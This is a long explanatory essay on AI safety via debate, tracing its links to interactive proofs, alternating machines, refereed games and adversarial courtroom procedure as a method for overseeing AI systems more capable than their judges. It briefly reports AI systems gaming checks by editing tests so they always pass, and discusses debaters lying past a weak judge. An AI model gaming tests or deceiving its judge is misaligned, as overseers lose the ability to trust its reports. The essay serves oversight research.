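# AI safety via debate: what it took from interactive proofs and the courtroom, and whether it is a new approach

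## The debate game and the question of whether it is new

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training pushes both systems towards whatever arguments win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers now mostly call it debate and treat it as one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work their supervisors cannot check directly.

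The main ideas in AI safety via debate seem to predate it. Complexity theorists have studied weak checkers and strong, untrustworthy advisers since the 1980s, and common-law courts have let opposing parties argue before lay jurors for much longer. These precedents leave open how much of debate was new in 2018, and whether applying a known structure to AI counts as a new approach.

### The supervision problem

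Most ways of shaping an AI system's behaviour need a person to judge whether the behaviour was good. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what that person must be able to do. On the easiest tasks, the person can demonstrate the task for the system to imitate. On harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise a good performance; the paper's example is a robot doing a backflip. On still harder tasks, the person can neither perform the task nor judge the result. An answer may look fine but contain a flaw that the person would never find alone. If a second system points out a supposed flaw, the person may not be able to tell whether it is real.

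Work like this is now common. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent working on a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, most of which its instructions don't spell out. It might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the analysis around the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to catch that from the finished output. Sometimes reviewers lack time more than skill. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract. A person could read every clause, but doing so to produce a single training label would take far too long.

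Li and colleagues point out that much recent progress in AI relies on tasks with an automatic check, such as numerical answers, formal proofs and test suites for code. Without such a check, people have to judge the results. Even with one, systems have learned to cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. Nobody has a settled answer to this, and according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano himself thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligent system.

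### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of debate in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

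The judge works from instructions in ordinary language. The paper suggests that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing". Nobody gives the judge the right answer or tells either debater which side to take. Once training is over, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer. The idea is that a system with long practice at defending its answers will open with one it can defend.

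The training uses self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself and learns from the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, reached superhuman strength this way. Both sides start as beginners and improve together, so neither faces a hopelessly weak or strong opponent. In debate this balance also matters for safety, because a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent couldn't expose. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict them and using it to score most of the games.

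The approach depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium, and that debaters trained this way would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. Developers would be tempted to skip a safe method that produced much weaker systems.

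The paper presents its central claim as an empirical one, which may be true in some settings and false in others. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and they find the assumption of truthfulness the most worrying. The objection is slightly unfair to the 2018 design, whose rules do not appoint an honest debater. Training is supposed to produce honesty because honesty is the winning strategy. The worry then becomes whether honesty does win, which requires that lies be harder to defend than the truth before the judge in question.

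### One line of argument for a whole tree

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, one debater, answers Alaska. Bob, the other, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and at this point the judge would probably side with him. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

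It matters that the debate continues after the judge feels sure. The judge might have felt quite sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and then just as sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, having never heard of the expedited service.

Those four statements leave a lot unsaid, including that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, that it is currently February, and that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport for an American. The full case for any destination is a tree containing every possible opening, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies. With ten sensible things to say at each turn, a debate of six statements could take a million different paths through the tree. No judge could read them all, and in a debate the judge sees only one.

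A single line of argument can be enough because a debater who wants to win picks the strongest available reply at every turn. If Bob had a better objection to Alaska than suggesting Bali, Bob would have used it, so when Alice survives Bob's best attack, the judge can infer that Alice would have survived the weaker ones too. Irving and colleagues compare this with watching two professionals play Go. The right first move depends on an astronomical number of possible games, and an amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end. One game between strong players is decent evidence about the rest.

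For the same reason, Alice should lose if Alice answers the Bali suggestion with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", though this rule would seem harsh between friends. Switching destinations concedes that Bali is better than Alaska, and Alice could have opened with Hawaii.

But the inference is reliable only if the debaters play well. A perfect Alice would probably not have raised the passport, because she would have known that Bob could reply with the expedited service, so the example illustrates the mechanics better than strong play. It also suits questions that a single point can settle, but Irving and colleagues concede that many judgements depend on several weak pieces of evidence added together. They suggest letting one debater summarise the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary, and they are unsure whether this gives the right result in general.

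### Solving, checking and playing

The 2018 paper makes its theoretical case using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources, usually time or memory, needed to solve them. A problem is usually considered manageable if the resources needed grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Exponential growth soon becomes unmanageable because each small addition to the problem multiplies the work.

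P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is a large Sudoku grid, which may take enormous effort to complete but is quick to check once completed. Every problem in P is also in NP, and nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a computer can try every candidate solution, erasing each one before starting the next. It also contains questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A player who claims a forced win cannot prove it with a single sequence of moves, because the claim covers every reply the opponent might make.

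Irving and colleagues compare complexity classes to forms of supervision. P corresponds to a person who answers the question directly, and NP to a person who checks an answer found by an AI system. PSPACE corresponds to a person who judges a debate of many rounds. They show that if the debaters were perfect, a judge limited to polynomial time could decide any question in PSPACE. They call the correspondence an analogy and do not expect real systems to handle every question in that class.

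### Proofs and trials

An interactive proof, introduced by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1985, is an exchange of messages between a powerful but untrustworthy prover and a weak but honest verifier. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with some small probability. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend insists that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they do not, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore give the man excellent grounds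 for believing that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference. He is protected from deception because the friend cannot see the coin toss. In debate, the debaters are the provers and the judge is the verifier, and the judge is protected mainly by the debaters' opposition to each other.

An adversarial trial also relies on an opponent. In the United States and other common-law countries, two opposed parties gather the evidence, present it and attack each other's case before a neutral judge or jury, who mostly listens. Under the inquisitorial procedure of countries such as France and Italy, the court itself takes an active part in investigating the facts. The argument for the adversarial system is that each party has a strong motive to find evidence the other would rather leave out. Judges and juries are fallible, and the rules of evidence are partly designed with that in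 mind. Cullen O'Keefe's *Parallels between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* explains that American evidence law presumes that relevant evidence is admissible. Most of its rules are exceptions, and many of those exclude material that would mislead a jury more than inform it.

### Three views of what debate is

If the structure was already known, there are roughly three ways to answer whether using it on AI systems stronger than their judges is a new approach.

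One view is that debate is a proof system applied to AI. Complexity theorists had already worked out what a weak verifier can learn from strong provers with opposed interests, and "AI safety via debate" (2018) put a human in the verifier's role.

Another view is that debate applies courtroom procedure to AI. Courts have long made opposing parties bring out facts for people who could not have found them on their own, and AI debate can borrow the rules that courts developed for doing so.

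The last claim is that debate is a new training method. The debaters are trained on the verdicts from many games. The idea grew out of amplification, an earlier training proposal by Christiano in which a person splits a hard question into parts and copies of an AI answer them.

This sorting is for convenience, and few authors hold any of the three views in pure form. Irving and colleagues offer some support for each. They prove a theorem about PSPACE, call legal argument a useful analogy, and report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post announcing the paper, compares the debaters both to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury and to game-playing programs trained by self-play. Complexity theorists also disagree about whether debate is new. Li and colleagues write that the idea of unbounded provers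 convincing a polynomial-time verifier was "already present" in work from 1981 on alternating Turing machines, an abstract model of computation. Chen and colleagues, writing three months earlier, call debate "a new model of interactive proofs" and date it to 2018.

The views disagree on some points that evidence can help resolve. One is whether debate was derived from interactive proofs. How Irving and his co-authors arrived at debate is a matter of record, and similarity to interactive proofs does not show that debate came from them. Another is whether the guarantees of interactive proofs still hold for AI debate. This matters most to the proof-system view, which is much less interesting if the theorems do not apply when the judge is a person and the debaters have limited computing power.

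The courtroom view depends more on whether argument between opponents helps a weaker judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found gains for people and mixed effects for language models. The training view also depends on whether verdicts make good rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) addresses this directly by studying debate as a way to label a stronger model's answers for training.

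Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". It can mean a new mathematical object, a new use for an old one, or a training procedure that nobody had tried before. People who accept all the same facts about debate could therefore still disagree about whether it is new.

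## View one: debate is a proof system applied to AI

The proof-system view has some support from Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate proposal. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a "natural high-level correspondence" between training methods in machine learning and interactive proofs, and gives the 2018 proposal as its example.

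Besides interactive proofs, complexity theorists have studied contests in which two opponents with unlimited computing power compete before a judge with limited computing power. This work began in 1976, and by 1993 some theorists were calling these contests debates.

### A machine that plays both sides

An ordinary program runs one step at a time. Theorists also study an imaginary machine that can split into many branches at once and outputs yes if at least one branch does. Such a machine could solve a large Sudoku grid quickly by checking every possible completion at the same time, each in its own branch. The problems it can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in NP.

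*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981, with preliminary versions in 1976) added a second kind of split. At some splits, one branch answering yes is still enough, but at others every branch must answer yes. The paper describes each split as a process that starts several child processes, waits for their answers, combines them with an "or" or an "and", and passes the result to its parent.

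The extra kind of split makes the machine much more powerful. In polynomial time, an alternating machine can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. If its memory is limited to a polynomial amount but its time is not, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time.

This definition can be read as a game between two players. Alice wants the machine to answer yes and chooses the branch at every "or", while Bob wants it to answer no and chooses at every "and". The machine answers yes exactly when Alice can force a win whatever Bob does. Chandra and colleagues mention winning strategies in combinatorial games as a natural application. Neither player needs to be trustworthy, because people only have to rely on the mechanical check at the end of the chosen branch.

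The paper is modest about all this, and remarks that the "ultimate usefulness of alternation remains to be seen".

### One prover, then two

The interactive proofs of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff have only one prover, whom the verifier does not trust. The verifier guards against being fooled by tossing coins that the prover can't see, as the man with the two balls did. László Babai proposed a similar system in the same year, 1985, but his prover can see the tosses.

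For several years, many theorists doubted that a single prover could convince a verifier of much beyond NP. Then Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that a single prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any question in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

The proof turns the original logical claim into an equivalent claim about a polynomial, and the verifier repeatedly asks about the polynomial's value at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than ten points. So if the prover gives a false polynomial and the verifier picks one of a million points at random, the chance that the false polynomial has the correct value there is at most 1 in 100,000. Otherwise, the prover is committed to a second false claim about a smaller problem. This continues until the verifier can check the claim without help.

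Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz added a second prover in the late 1980s. One prover argues that the answer is yes, the other argues that it is no, and a weak referee, who knows only that one of them is right, has to find out which. This is called a refereed game. Later writers on AI debate tend to cite *Making games short* (1997), by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, when they discuss it.

In a refereed game, the referee may talk to each prover privately. According to *Class Description*, games in which the referee's coin tosses are public can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. If the referee may keep secrets, the games can settle everything in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Feige and Kilian with showing that games with polynomially many turns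 can settle everything in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo with showing that they can settle nothing outside it. Feige and Kilian also found that one turn for each prover, with both moving at once, is enough for PSPACE.

Meanwhile, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues had started using the word "debate". Their 1995 paper, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, begins with a voter who is too busy to catch more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. In the formal version, two powerful players take turns writing on a tape, one claiming that the answer to a question is yes and the other that it is no. A polynomial-time verifier then looks at the tape and names the winner. The paper calls the set of all possible exchanges a debate tree, and any actual debate is one path through it. Irving and colleagues describe their game in nearly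 the same terms.

The verifier has to read surprisingly little of the debate. If the players follow the right format, the verifier can toss a few coins to choose which bits to read and still decide any question in PSPACE with only a limited chance of error. The number of bits it reads stays the same however long the debate runs. A companion paper, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993), deals with debates in which one of the two players moves at random. "Debater" was therefore a technical term 25 years before anyone applied it to AI systems.

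The last step before 2018 was practical. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum consider a client with a weak computer who pays several servers to run a program. The client has no reason to trust any particular server, but is sure to get the correct result as long as at least one is honest. They built a prototype, Quin, which handles ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers.

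### From one judge to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues build up to their main theorem by starting with the judge alone. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that reads a statement q and answers true or false.

Suppose a hospital has two hundred nurses, and the statement is that a particular rota puts enough of them on every shift. H can check this by counting. Irving and colleagues write this case as H(q). It corresponds to the complexity class P, and they match it with supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce answers that people can already give.

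Now suppose the question is whether any rota could fill every shift without breaking anyone's contract. Finding one might take a very long time, but if Alice proposes a rota x, H only has to count again. The question is now whether there is some x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this form are in NP. The matching training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system finds solutions and a person scores them.

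A manager might also want to know whether some rota would still work no matter which twenty nurses were absent. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose twenty nurses out of two hundred, but H doesn't need to go through them. Alice proposes a rota x, Bob names the twenty nurses y who will call in sick, and H checks whether those left are enough. Bob wants the rota to fail, so he will name the twenty whose absence does the most damage. The formula is now ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is an x such that, for every y, H says yes. If Alice may then move the remaining nurses between shifts, she gets another turn, z, and the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z).

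Each extra turn lets debate settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, while H never does anything harder than counting. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

Such a debate also covers *every* problem in PSPACE, though this is less obvious. Suppose that everything a program keeps track of fits into 1,000 bits. The program can then be in at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, so it either stops within that many steps or loops forever. Alice claims that it ends by answering yes. No judge could follow the whole run, but Alice can state exactly what the memory holds at the halfway point, and Bob can say which half of the run he disputes. Alice then states what the memory holds halfway through that half, and so on. After a thousand halvings they are arguing about a single step, which H can check.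 Each round has the form "there is a midpoint such that, for both halves, the claim holds", which is an ∃ followed by a ∀.

Debates of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE either. A computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win by trying the lines of play one at a time and reusing the same memory for each.

None of this was new in 2018. Irving and colleagues prove their theorem in two sentences, and the first relies on Theorem 8.9 in Michael Sipser's standard textbook on computation. According to that theorem, any problem in PSPACE can be translated into the question of whether some formula with alternating ∃s and ∀s is true. Sipser's proof uses the halving trick described above.

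Such formulas had been read as debates before 2018. Some years earlier, Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* defined a debate system as an interaction between two competing debaters with unlimited computing power, supervised by a verifier with limited power. His first theorem is that debate systems with a polynomial-time verifier solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. He credits this result to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976 and to the 1981 paper on alternation. He credits the levels below PSPACE, which have fixed numbers of turns, to Stockmeyer and to Celia Wrathall, also in 1976.

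Theorists had therefore proved the result for every complexity class in the 2018 paper's hierarchy more than forty years earlier. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to match these classes with methods of training AI.

### Counting primes against a liar

The 2018 paper illustrates the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small example, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn she must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her previous claim. Bob then picks the half where he thinks her figure is false.

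| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | neither is prime | 9 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 9 is 3 times 3, and rules against her.

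If a total is false, at least one of the two figures that add up to it must be false, so Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else but couldn't have got rid of it. If she had claimed six and split her totals truthfully, every half Bob could pick would have been correct, and he could not have won.

The judge only has to do some addition and test whether one number is prime. This work hardly increases as the problem grows. There are about 10³⁰ numbers with up to a hundred binary digits, and a debate about how many of them are prime takes a hundred halvings. The fastest direct counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly a million billion steps.

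But the judge depends heavily on Bob. If Bob had started by picking the range from 1 to 8, where Alice's figure was right, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. Even after Bob wins, the judge knows only that seven is wrong, not that six is right. Bob would have beaten Alice the same way if he had known the answer was six and announced five. To find out the number, the judge needs a debate in which Alice claims six and wins.

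### The same search on two servers

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum use nearly the same moves to settle disputes between servers. Suppose two servers run a program of a trillion steps and return different results. The client asks each server for a fingerprint of the program's memory at the halfway point. A fingerprint is a short string computed from the memory by a hash function, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find two different memories with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverged in the second half of the run, and otherwise they diverged in the first. The client then repeats the test on the half where they diverged. After about forty rounds, the client has found a single step that the servers began in the same state but finished in different ones. The client runs that step itself and learns which server was wrong.

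In the prime debate, Alice's false total corresponds to the false result, her figures for the two halves correspond to the fingerprints, and testing whether 9 is prime corresponds to running the single disputed step. The main difference is who finds the disputed half. In the prime debate, Alice makes all the claims and Bob chooses which half to examine. With two servers, both make claims and the client finds the disputed half by comparing them. The fingerprints also save work, because the client never has to read the memory itself, which might be gigabytes in size.

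Irving and colleagues also describe a version for simulations. Alice gives the state of the simulation at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the lie, and they keep halving until they disagree about only one step. This is more or less refereed delegation without the fingerprints. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the same halving as a warm-up exercise in their slides for a conference talk on doubly-efficient debate. In the exercise, one debater supplies the "middle" state of a program, the other asks for the middle of either half, and the judge checks that the last two states are one step apart.

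These protocols would be hard to tell apart by their mathematics alone, but they were meant for different users. A client who doubts a server could run the program themselves, given enough time, and everyone agrees on what running it correctly means. A person judging an argument about a research plan has no such program to run.

### Opponents and coin tosses

Writers who classify debate as a proof system usually start from interactive proofs with a single prover. That is probably the wrong starting point, because a system with one prover protects the judge from being misled in a quite different way than one with two opponents.

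If a coin replaced Bob in the prime debate, Alice could keep her lie in one half at each halving and tell the truth about the other. The coin would catch her only if it landed on the false half four times in a row, a chance of one in sixteen. For the numbers with up to a hundred binary digits, the chance is about one in 10³⁰. Random questions alone therefore can't replace an opponent who knows where the lie is. Shamir's polynomials make random questions effective by changing the claim so that a lie about the whole becomes a lie about almost every point the verifier might pick.

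A verifier questioning a single prover needs random coin tosses to handle problems beyond NP. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, so the verifier would only be checking an ordinary written proof. The 2018 debate game reaches PSPACE without coin tosses.

Drucker describes Shamir's theorem as one about debate systems in which one of the debaters "plays completely random strings". On that description, the single-prover proof is a special kind of debate, which reverses the usual view that debate derives from interactive proofs.

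As Chen and colleagues point out, the debate theorem also differs from IP = PSPACE in that it relativizes, meaning that it stays true when all parties can consult the same black box. This difference matters a great deal if the black box represents human judgement.

Alternation is therefore a closer ancestor of debate, and the two are mathematically the same. But an alternating machine has provers and a judge only if we interpret it as a game. Refereed games have both explicitly, but the referee can hide information from the players, whereas in the basic 2018 game both debaters see everything. The debate systems of the 1990s are probably the closest match, since two opposed players argue openly before a weak judge. Their verifiers use coin flips to reduce how much they have to read, though Drucker's ordinary debate system uses no coin flips.

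AI debate doesn't fit the theory exactly. In a debate system, one player must argue for yes and the other for no. The AI debaters choose their own answers, and if both choose the same one, there is no disagreement for the theory to apply to. More seriously, the theorem requires a judge who is always right about the final, simple question. If the judge thought 9 was prime, Alice would win with her false total despite everything Bob had done in the previous four rounds. A computer program can test a small number for primality without error, but people are less reliable, and an opponent with unlimited computing power would know exactly which simple questions they get wrong.

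### Who gets the credit

Papers disagree about where the equation DEBATE = PSPACE came from. Chen and colleagues credit it to the 2018 paper, as do *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Drucker had earlier credited what is mathematically the same equation to work from 1976. The name of the class probably comes from the 2018 paper, which would explain why later papers credit it with the equation too.

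*Debate is efficient with your time* also returns to the busy voter's problem. It introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. For problems in PSPACE, that number grows only as the logarithm of the size of the input, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of bits to what the judge must read. In the earlier work by Condon and colleagues, the judge read only a fixed number of bits in total, but relied on coin tosses and had some chance of error.

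Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave a fuller history in 2023. They begin with single-prover results such as IP = PSPACE, then explain that these theorems fail once a computation can consult a black box of human judgements. Their own theorems depend on competition between provers, which avoids this problem. They also cite Feige and Kilian's two competing provers as earlier work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives earlier work the most credit. It says that Chandra and his co-authors introduced, "with different terminology", the question of what a polynomial-time verifier can learn from arguments between unbounded provers. It also mentions Feige and Kilian's stronger results and the similar model that Canetti and his co-authors used for delegating computation. Irving is one of debate's inventors, so by co-writing this paper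 he in effect agrees that the theoretical question was decades old. Li and colleagues cite the same three works.

Guan and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that work on interactive proofs *for scalable oversight* started with the 2018 paper. On this view, Irving and his co-authors get credit for applying interactive proofs to oversight, and earlier researchers keep credit for the mathematics.

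Guan and colleagues also show that applying a proof system to AI can change the proof system. When the prover is an AI model running on the verifier's own hardware, the verifier can save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. A client can't do this to a server on someone else's premises. Guan and colleagues use this ability to build a new kind of single-prover proof, which they call a rewindable interactive proof. It works for computations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers were wrong.

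In their experiment, the black box was a small image classifier, like the judge in the 2018 paper's experiment. The verifier typically queried it between 74 and 80 times, even for a computation that would have needed 67 million queries if run directly. The toy task was a majority vote over random glimpses of a handwritten digit. They admit that a verifier could have got the same answer without a prover by sampling a few dozen glimpses.

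The 2018 theorem does not depend on anything specific to AI. It requires debaters with opposed interests and unlimited computing power, and the proof would also work for rival cloud companies that met those conditions.

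## View two: debate is courtroom procedure applied to AI

The PSPACE theorem assumes a judge who always gets the last, simple question right, which courts have never had. In an American malpractice case, twelve jurors with no medical training may have to decide whether a surgeon made a mistake after hearing two other surgeons disagree about it. The jurors probably could not tell a good operation from a bad one by watching it, but they can still reach a sensible verdict if each expert points out what is wrong with the other's account.

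This is nearly the same problem as supervising an AI system that knows more than its overseer, which is the best argument for the courtroom view. Complexity theorists have proved theorems about idealized judges, but courts have long experience with real ones, including experience in noticing how the procedure goes wrong.

Irving and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of when legal argument leads to the truth would help people design AI debates. O'Keefe's essay on evidence law extends the comparison to the rules on what jurors may hear.

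### How lawyers entered the criminal trial

Criminal trials led by lawyers are more recent than they seem. Sedley, an English judge reviewing John Langbein's history of the subject, describes what happened to an Englishman charged with robbery three hundred years ago. A local magistrate questioned him and held him in jail until the King's justices next visited. A jury of property-owners then tried him, in less than an hour, on an indictment he had never seen. He could not have a lawyer, even if he could afford one, or give sworn evidence, and he would probably hang if the jury convicted him.

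People defended this arrangement as a way of finding the truth. *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England* (Lemmings, 2005) quotes at length from a 1721 treatise by William Hawkins, who thought that an honest defence needed no skill. He thought an innocent man's plain manner would move a jury more than any advocate's eloquence, and a guilty man's speech and face might give him away, but only if he spoke for himself.

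Jurors asked questions too. At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, a burglar testified against his partner in 1732, saying the man had gone back to a house for a third time after a woman inside called out. A juror asked how the man had dared. The witness replied that they had left some of the goods outside, so there was little danger.

This system began to fail when only one side had professional help. Government departments such as the Treasury, the Mint and the Post Office appointed solicitors to handle prosecutions and increasingly paid barristers as well, and private prosecutors later copied them. London also had thief-takers, who made money from rewards for convictions. Some worked with disreputable solicitors to invent evidence and coach witnesses. In the mid-1730s, after several scandals in which innocent people stood trial on such evidence, judges began to let defence barristers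 question witnesses. Langbein conjectures that the judges thought trials had come to favour the prosecution too much and wanted to correct this.

Larson (2023) argues in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America* that American jurisdictions extended the right to counsel to felony defendants before England did, in the first decades of the century.

The change was slow. Two-thirds of Old Bailey trials in 1800 still had no lawyers, and defence barristers could not address the jury on their clients' behalf until 1836. But the purpose of the trial had already started to change. In 1790 William Garrow, the leading defence barrister of the time, defended a coachman accused of stealing a harness from a former employer. Garrow's questions suggested that the harness was a perk in place of unpaid wages, and that the employer was vindictive. He then said he would call no witnesses and advised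 the coachman to say nothing. The judge directed the jury to acquit.

A century earlier, saying nothing would have been a terrible defence. Now the prosecution had to prove its case, and the defence could use the trial to test it. Jurors had mostly stopped asking questions. According to Lemmings, by the 1820s they were passive spectators whose only part was to vote.

Adversarial trial therefore began when judges admitted a second partisan to offset the one already there. Nobody had first worked out that hearing two partisans would lead a jury to the truth. In one respect, this origin makes the courtroom a better precedent for AI debate, since a person who relies on a single persuasive AI system is much like a jury that hears only a professional prosecutor. But it also makes the procedure's long history weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems.

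### The case against leaving it to the parties

Langbein himself thinks the repair did a lot of damage. *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* describes how lawyers took over the trial between the 1690s and the 1780s, and in a passage that Sedley quotes, Langbein calls the result "a material worsening of the truth deficit". He thinks the old trial was at least an attempt to find the truth, however poor, while the new one left the evidence to two parties, either of whom might prefer that the truth stay hidden.

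Sedley finds this unconvincing. He argues that a man who had to speak for himself or die was not taking part in a collaborative search for the truth, and he sees no sense in which the old trial was better at finding it. He also notes Langbein's concession that partisanship on two sides may have been better than partisanship on one. This matters for AI debate because the alternative to two persuasive systems will often be a single persuasive system.

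The American judge Jerome Frank had made a broader attack in his book *Courts on Trial* (1949). Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, explains that Frank worried about how poorly trial courts gathered facts, and discusses Frank's chapter "The Fight Theory vs the Truth Theory". Frank complained that lawyers try to win, and that one good way to win is to make an honest witness look unreliable. He compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

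This directly challenges the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer may only need to make the true answer look equally doubtful. Frank may have been too pessimistic about this, since Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, found more truth-telling among competing experts than game theory predicts.

Langbein would prefer to have the judge find the facts. *The German Advantage Revisited* (1998) summarises his account of German civil procedure, in which judges go "digging for facts" while the lawyers nominate witnesses, suggest lines of inquiry and argue about the law. Timmerbeil, who compares the use of experts in German and American civil trials, quotes Langbein's description of the German judge as "examiner-in-chief". German courts usually appoint their own expert, so the judge does not have to choose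 between two experts hired by the parties. Bryant questions Langbein's conception of procedural justice in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, and Ronald Allen published a reply to him with "Idealization and Caricature" in its title.

Whoever is right about Germany, this alternative is hard to use on a system much more capable than its overseer. A judge who investigates the facts has to know where to look, and supervision would be much easier if the overseer knew that. The overseer could ask another AI system to investigate, but would then need some reason to trust that system.

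Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, note that even in so-called inquisitorial countries, the parties to a civil case present most of the evidence. The main difference from adversarial systems is how much the judge controls the presentation through questions and requests. An AI debate could also take a middle course, with a judge who interrupts as the jurors of 1732 did.

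Some defenders of adversarial trial would keep it even if it were worse at finding the truth. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) defends it on grounds of individual dignity. As a contrast, it cites a Bulgarian lawyer who opened the defence in a treason trial by explaining that in a socialist state the defence must help the prosecution find the objective truth. A country might reasonably not want such lawyers, even if its verdicts were accurate. But nobody proposes AI debate for the sake of the debaters, so the courtroom view has to rest entirely on whether the procedure gets the right answer.

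### When opposed parties tell a judge everything

Economists began to turn the argument for opposed advocates into formal models in the 1980s. A small case shows the basic idea.

Suppose a buyer sues the seller of a second-hand boat, and the judge has to set the damages. Of the six facts that matter, four should each raise the award by £500 and two should each lower it by £500. The judge knows none of them and starts from a guess of £3,000. Adjusting for all six would bring her to the correct award of £4,000. Both parties know all six facts and can withhold any of them, but they cannot fake one because the judge can check whatever they show her.

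If only the seller gives evidence, he mentions the two facts that help him, and a judge who takes this at face value awards £2,000. If the buyer also gives evidence, she mentions the other four, and the judge awards £4,000. The judge doesn't need to be clever or know anything about boats. Every fact that hurts one party helps the other, so one of them always wants to mention it.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts established a general version of this result in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). If the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

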